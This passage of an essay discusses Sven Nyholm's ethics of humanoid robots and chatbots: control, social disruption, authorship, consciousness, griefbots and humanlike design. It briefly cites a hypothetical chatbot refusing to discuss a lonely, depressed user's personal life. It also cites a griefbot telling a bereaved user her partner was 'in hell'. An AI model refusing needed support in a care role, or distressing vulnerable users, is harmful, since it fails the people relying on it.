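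Ishiguro has also made a robotic copy of himself. Nyholm suggests that his control over this robot might count as extended self-control, since it represents him. A robotic copy of somebody else would be worse than Erica. Nyholm suspects that many people would be very uncomfortable if someone made a robot copy of them and sold it to a stranger who had complete control over it. He concludes that robots under complete control should not look like any particular real people, except perhaps the people who control them. The discomfort is weak evidence for his view of control, because many people would also object to a stranger buying a wax figure of them, which has no behavior to control.

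Nyholm thinks the best solution is to avoid creating humanoid robots unless there is a very strong reason that could help outweigh the symbolic problem. Alternatively, people might control such robots in a way that shows they find doing so distasteful, or that at least acknowledges that it is wrong to try to control real human beings.

A therapeutic benefit could be a strong enough reason to make a robot look human. Kaspar, a robot used in experimental treatment of children with autism, may need a human form to be of any use, and the adults around it can avoid treating it in ways that suggest a wish to control a person. Nyholm sees no such need for the Tesla Bot, but Lemaignan and colleagues (2026) list arguments for humanoid robots, including that a humanlike form is the most efficient one for doing human jobs in human workplaces. That is a reason to give a factory robot arms and legs but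 not a face like Erica's, so the symbolic problem could remain small even if Nyholm is wrong about the Tesla Bot's shape.

If controlling a robot that looks human is wrong only because of what the control represents, signalling distaste for it can remove the problem by changing what it represents. The same gesture would not excuse a slave owner, because real people would still be enslaved. In practice, however, people who find such control distasteful are unlikely to buy the robot, and those who enjoy it have no reason to signal distaste.

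### Is it always wrong to control a person?

The second step of the argument, that controlling another person is bad in itself, has an obvious exception in parents, who control their children. In a companion paper for the Robophilosophy 2022 conference, Nyholm accepts that parents may, and perhaps must, exercise some control over small children, but adds that complete control becomes more problematic as children mature. He also finds it plausible that the worry about humanoid robots is really a worry on behalf of other human beings. This answers critics who ask whom the owner of an obedient robot could be wronging.

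In 2023 a critic extended the exception to adults. Employers have considerable control over their employees, generals over soldiers, and the head of a research project over its members. Such control is often unobjectionable and sometimes a duty, so representing it need not be wrong either. Nyholm still has to explain why the owner of a humanoid robot resembles an abusive partner more than a reasonable manager.

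The same critic doubts that anyone wants complete control. A jealous man may want to decide what his girlfriend wears and whom she meets, but not how often she blinks. Total control over an AI system would also defeat the purpose of having one, which is to let it do some things by itself. The critic therefore proposes speaking of "considerable" control, with limits set by the robot's purpose. The owner of an emotional support robot could make sure that it is safe and therapeutic, but forcing it to have sex or utter slurs would probably be unacceptable.

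The critic is right that the premise is too broad if it covers every kind of control. But an employee agreed to the job, can resign, and is free of the manager in the evening. None of this is true of Erica, whose owner can command anything at any hour. His control represents slavery much better than it represents employment. He would never bother with most details, but slave owners didn't either, and they could still interfere whenever they liked. Nyholm can avoid the objection with a narrower premise, that it is wrong to have unlimited power over an adult who cannot leave, and this is enough for a case like Erica's.

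The limits the critic suggests for the support robot also fit Nyholm's view better than the critic's own. If the robot has no mind, forcing it to have sex doesn't hurt it, so the most likely reason to object is what the act represents.

### From one robot to a society's norms

Nyholm's most recent work on humanoid robots focuses more on how they affect a society's norms than on how owners may treat them. It appears in a volume on cultural sustainability, which Hakli, Nyholm and Nørskov (2026) introduce with the concern that the side effects of technology are endangering human cultures and current ways of living. In *Social Robots*, Nyholm (2026) doubts that social robots fit well with the aim of sustaining a culture. He argues that they are socially disruptive, and that more humanlike robots are more disruptive.

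His reason is that people have traditionally dealt with technology differently from how they deal with each other. They don't need to be polite to a dishwasher, for example. A humanlike robot brings technology into social interaction, so people must either extend the norms of human interaction to it or develop separate norms. Friedman (2025), in *Artefacts of Change*, describes a related kind of disruption, in which people become uncertain when a concept applies. The long argument over whether robots can be moral patients or legal persons is an example.

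Readers will accept the argument about control only if they think a robot can represent a person in a morally important way. The argument about disruption depends only on people being unsure how to behave toward humanoid robots. Even Müller could grant that while insisting that Erica is like a toaster. Nyholm argues that Bryson and Gunkel, who seem to disagree sharply, both support the claim that social robots are disruptive. However, disruption is a weaker reason against building such robots because it can be good, as it was when the abolition of slavery disrupted many norms.

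The choice between extended and separate norms also affects the control dilemma. If people extend to Erica the norm against controlling other adults, they can't keep the robot under complete control, and the safety problem returns. Separate norms could permit an off switch without suggesting slavery, much as current norms permit keeping dogs, but not friends, on leads. Such norms would be easy to follow with the Tesla Bot but harder with Erica, because people's first, intuitive response would be to see a woman.

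## Chatbots: friend, tool or illusion

A chatbot has no face or body for people to respond to, but it produces language, which may be an even stronger cue. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment in which one-year-olds watched an adult talk to a box covered in brown fur, which answered in beeps. When the box turned to one side, the babies looked that way too, as they would with a person but not with an inanimate object. The box did not look like any person or animal they knew, so they were probably responding to the back-and-forth of the conversation.

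In an interview with Miller (2026), *AI ethicist Sven Nyholm discusses authorship, consciousness, and governing smart machines*, Nyholm points out that using a chatbot feels just like texting a person. The user writes something, waits a little and gets a reply, as if someone had been typing. Even a very simple program can give this impression. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a chatbot that followed a few rules about keywords, and wrote that it showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding".

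In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, whose job included chatting with the company's language model LaMDA to check it for discriminatory speech, became convinced that the model was sentient and deserved the rights of an employee. Google denied the claim and later fired him. Reinecke and colleagues suspect that his questions helped to confirm what he already believed, since one of them assumed that LaMDA wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient. They compare this with an experiment in which people walked through a virtual forest after being told that they had either a 5% or a 95% chance of meeting another being. The forest was always empty, but people given the higher chance reported seeing another being more often.

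Few people go as far as Lemoine, but Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, cites a 2024 study in which 67% of participants attributed some degree of conscious experience to ChatGPT. "Some degree" can be very little, so the figure doesn't mean that two-thirds of people think they are talking to somebody. In a separate survey, people saw more humanlike qualities in ChatGPT after reading examples of its conversations, especially if they often used such chatbots. That suggests the language itself has an effect, though some people may use chatbots often because they already see them as more humanlike.

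### Switching between friend and tool

Nyholm has the impression that people commonly treat a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner and then use the same chatbot to write an essay that they hand in for a grade. Suppose a student called Lena tells a chatbot that she has quarrelled with her sister and can't concentrate. It replies that it is sorry to hear this and would like to know what happened. Lena feels that someone has read her message, thought about it and sympathised. A computer produced the reply by splitting her message into small units of text, turning them into numbers, and repeatedly calculating which unit was likely to come next and adding it. Sympathetic words were likely because people usually answer such messages with sympathy.

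Lena explains the quarrel, and the next reply mentions her trouble concentrating. The same listener seems to her to have remembered what she said. But a specialised version of the model in a different data centre may have handled her second message. Nyholm takes this point from a paper by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. The computers that produced the second reply had her first message only because the service sent them the conversation so far.

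At ten o'clock Lena asks for 1,500 words on Hume, which she plans to hand in under her own name. She no longer imagines a listener, though the computers are doing the same kind of calculation as they were an hour earlier.

Nyholm considers such switching natural. He compares it to a doctor in a small town who has a drink with a friend one day, has to treat him as a body on the operating table the next, and plays tennis with him a few weeks later. But the patient really is both a friend and a body. Lena's chatbot is certainly a tool, but it is doubtful whether it is anything like a friend.

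The essay raises a question about authorship, on which Nyholm is writing a short book. He argues that the less a person does and the more the AI does, the weaker the person's claim to be the author. Lena could list the chatbot as a co-author, as a few publications have done with ChatGPT, but Nyholm asks what that co-author would be. It might be the whole system, including the general model, the data centres and the copies running on different computers. Or that system might be too scattered to count as an individual anyone can point to. He calls this the "elusive author problem" and concludes that some texts will have no author.

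Scattering alone does not show that a chatbot cannot be an author. Large organisations have offices in many cities and still publish reports for which people can hold them responsible. Not every chatbot is scattered, either. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, note that users can run some models on their own computers. Lena could then point to a single machine, but it would be no more of an author, so the case against AI authorship has to rest on what the system lacks. Scattering is better evidence that Lena is wrong about what she is talking to. Nyholm thinks something is there, but something very different from what the chatbot's design suggests.

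### Debatably conscious systems

Lena would be less mistaken if the system that answered her had experiences. In the second part of the interview, which Miller published eleven days later, Nyholm doubts that anyone will build conscious AI soon. He thinks training data can explain why chatbots produce text about feelings. People write a lot about their own experiences, and language models reproduce patterns in human writing. With the right prompts, the most likely next words will look as if they came from someone conscious.

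Nyholm also thinks that a conscious being probably needs a physical body with sensors, and has to interact with an environment that it experiences. He mentions that Elon Musk once called self-driving cars "semi-conscious robots on wheels", but does not claim that sensors are enough for consciousness. If he is right about bodies, then what makes people see a mind is different from what might produce one. People confide in chatbots, for example, even though a self-driving car would be a better candidate for consciousness.

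Nyholm does not expect this dispute to end soon. He fears that AI systems will soon be what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls "debatably conscious", meaning that they count as conscious on some respectable theories but not on others. Prominent people already disagree. The biologist Richard Dawkins suggested in an op-ed that the chatbot Claude may be conscious, according to ScienceAlert's *Is AI Conscious?* (2026). Sandle's *Is artificial intelligence conscious?* (2026) reports that the philosopher Thomas Nagel dismisses the possibility of conscious chatbots, while Anthropic, which makes Claude, is introducing safeguards against abusive treatment of its models.

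This uncertainty makes it harder to call every attribution of mind a mistake, but a belief can be badly supported even if it is true. If a model would produce the same words whether or not it had experiences, its words are poor evidence either way. Lemoine would have reasoned badly even if LaMDA had turned out to be conscious.

People can also be right that a chatbot has a mind but wrong about what it thinks or feels. Even if Lena's chatbot has experiences of some kind, it may not have felt sorry when it produced the word "sorry". Nyholm's earlier warning that a robot's inner life would be robotic therefore still applies to a chatbot whose consciousness is debatable, whereas a warning that the chatbot has no inner life might turn out to be false.

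### Chatbots that imitate the dead

Some companies train a language model further on a dead person's messages and other writings so that relatives can talk to an imitation of them. One of these companies, YOV, advertises that "you never have to say goodbye". In *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?*, Campbell, Liu and Nyholm (2025) argue that a relationship with such a chatbot can't continue the relationship with the person who died, and can't in itself be as good for someone as a healthy close relationship with a human being.

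Their first argument starts from the premise that a relationship continues only if the same two individuals are in it. In the film *Swan Song*, a dying man secretly lets a clone with all his memories take his place at home. His wife notices nothing, but Campbell and colleagues think she has begun a new relationship. They compare her to a mother who takes one newborn twin home, believing the other has died. If someone then secretly swaps the twins, her relationship with the first baby does not continue with the second, however alike the babies are.

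The other premise is that the chatbot is not the same individual as the dead person. Companies often create these chatbots while the person is still alive, when the two are plainly distinct, and nothing happens to the chatbot when the person dies that could turn it into them. It is also not a continuation of the person's body or brain. Campbell and colleagues add that language models probably lack the beliefs and memories that, on psychological theories of identity, must persist for someone to remain the same person. This last point is disputable, but the argument does not need it, because even a conscious copy would be a different individual from the person it copies.

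They allow that a relationship with the dead may in some sense continue, as people keep it alive by visiting a grave or telling stories. A chatbot might help with this, but the user would then have a separate relationship, with the chatbot, that supports the older one.

Campbell and colleagues imagine that May has a friend, Jay, who behaves like an ideal companion but has no inner experience. Jay never chose the friendship and can't end it, puts May's needs before everything else, and describes days that never happened. May knows all this. Campbell and colleagues think her friendship with Jay is worse in itself than a good friendship with an ordinary person. They think the same is true of a relationship with a chatbot, which might also describe a day that never happened, such as an afternoon spent baking muffins.

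This is a good answer to a company that offers customers their old relationship back. It is less helpful to a widow, who can't have her husband back and wants to know whether the chatbot would do her good. Campbell and colleagues say only research can answer that. The chatbot might ease her grief or loneliness, but she might suffer a second loss if the company went bankrupt. One user of a service called Project December was distressed when the imitation of her dead partner told her he was "in hell".

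### Therapist, tutor or friend

What people should expect of a chatbot depends on its role as well as its nature. Earp and colleagues, a group of more than sixty that includes Nyholm, imagine a user telling a chatbot that he is lonely and depressed. The chatbot replies that it can't discuss his personal life and suggests that he look elsewhere for help. This reply would be a serious failure in a mental health screener but might be a sensible limit in a maths tutor.

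Earp and colleagues sort the norms of human relationships by four functions: care, transaction, hierarchy and mating. Close friends, for example, are supposed to help each other without expecting payment. People are likely to apply such norms to chatbots in similar roles. A chatbot can meet some of these expectations well, because it is always available and never gets tired. But it does not help people for their own sake, and the company that provides it is a third party to the relationship. In 2023 an update to the companion app Replika stopped it from responding to sexual advances, and some users said the change had harmed them.

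Earp and colleagues describe a dilemma for chatbots that act as friends or partners. Users who are constantly reminded that the chatbot doesn't really care about them may feel disappointed, but without the reminders they may reveal more about themselves than they otherwise would. Disappointment seems the smaller harm, since a disappointed user can still decide what to reveal.

Norms for each role are easier to apply to a chatbot that has only one role. A company can decide in advance what a maths tutor should refuse to discuss. Lena's chatbot was a confidant at nine o'clock and a ghostwriter at ten, so no single set of limits would have suited the whole evening.

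### Which arguments need a body

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nyholm (2026) discusses AI imitations of living and dead people, authorship, and artificial consciousness. The book presents these topics as new versions of old philosophical questions, including what gives life meaning and why consciousness matters. It focuses less on bodies than his work on robots does, and some of his earlier arguments apply to chatbots better than others.

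Nyholm's account of mind-reading and dual processing applies fully to chatbots. Lena can know how a language model works and still feel comforted. The problem of other minds is, if anything, harder with a chatbot, because its words are almost the only evidence she has about whether it has a mind. The worries about exploitation, deception and lost relationships also apply to companion chatbots, since none of these worries depends on a physical robot. But the idea that a human form evokes romantic feelings requires a body, or at least a picture of one.

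The symbolic argument applies only partly to chatbots, because an ordinary text assistant does not represent anyone in particular, whereas a chatbot that imitates a specific person does, even without a body. Campbell and colleagues describe chatbots of the dead as servile, because they must answer whenever the user wants and the user may be able to delete them. If it is bad to represent complete control over a person, it is worse for a husband to keep a chatbot of his late wife that can never refuse to talk than for someone to own a faceless factory robot.

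### How humanlike should a chatbot be?

Designers decide how many humanlike cues to give a chatbot. Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Humanizing Machines*, complain that researchers have concentrated on the risks of these cues and given designers little guidance. They distinguish four kinds of cue:

- perceptual, such as a face on the screen
- linguistic, such as "I" and "maybe"
- behavioural, such as planning a trip
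- cognitive, such as appearing to correct its own reasoning

Designers can make each kind of cue weaker or stronger, and Xiao and colleagues want designers to match them to what the system can do and what its users need.

Matching cues to ability is a sensible rule, since it would discourage giving a therapist's manner to a chatbot that can't recognise a crisis. Choosing cues for their function protects users less, because a company and its users may want different things. Xiao and colleagues list encouraging participation and simulating companionship among designers' purposes, and a cue that keeps a lonely person talking all night might serve both.

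Reinecke and colleagues see both benefits and risks of anthropomorphism in education. Students remembered more from teaching materials with some humanlike decoration, such as drawings of blood platelets with arms and legs, though the most humanlike versions worked no better than the least. But people tend to trust a voice assistant or a self-driving car more if it seems human, and students who trust a chatbot may accept its errors. Reinecke and colleagues propose that teachers show the class an AI-written analysis of *Hamlet* and point out any scenes that are not in the play. The evidence for benefits comes from pictures rather than chatbots, while the evidence for over-trust is slightly more direct because it includes a study in which people used an imitation of a language model.

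A more radical objection is that treating a chatbot as an equal violates the user's self-respect, whether or not it helps her. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) start from the idea that moral respect is reciprocal. When one person makes a demand on another, each has to recognise the other's standing. Chatbots can't do this, so a user who treats one as a moral equal gives it authority over her that she doesn't have over it. Van der Rijt et al. compare her to the Roman senators in the legend that Caligula tried to make his horse a consul. Having to take the horse's advice seriously would have humiliated the senators.

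They find little wrong with asking a chatbot for a weather forecast, more wrong with complaining to one or taking its advice, and most wrong with treating one as a companion. But they also object to asking a chatbot for the most reliable sources on the Middle East, because that presupposes judgement it does not have. This objection goes too far, since chess players follow a program's advice about good moves without treating it as an equal. Their objection is more convincing when a company makes customers complain to a chatbot, because a customer who complains wants someone to acknowledge the wrong, which a chatbot can't do.

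This view seems to conflict with Nyholm's symbolic argument against abusing humanlike machines, because van der Rijt and colleagues think showing a machine respect can be degrading. A user can satisfy both by neither abusing the chatbot nor deferring to it.

Experiments could help settle some of these questions, but few researchers have designed them for that purpose. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, searched five databases and three preprint repositories in October 2025 for ethical work on humanlike chatbots. From 910 records, including 291 duplicates, they kept 22 works, only six of which reported empirical studies. These works rarely connect an observed effect, such as users revealing more about themselves, to a particular design choice. Several recommend telling users that they are talking to an AI, but don't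 specify how such notices should work over time or what results should lead to a redesign.

Ferrario and colleagues left out experiments without an explicit ethical analysis, so there is more evidence about the effects of humanlike cues than their count suggests. They mention a 2025 meta-analysis by Stefanie Klein in which such cues made people respond slightly more socially to text chatbots, depending on the type of cue and the task. They conclude from the works they reviewed that simple cues that make a chatbot easier to use may be acceptable, and that the serious problems arise when it simulates empathy or a role such as friend or therapist. But they found no tests of ways to reduce humanlike cues, so a company that wanted to keep "I can help with that" and drop "I care about you" would have to test the effect itself.
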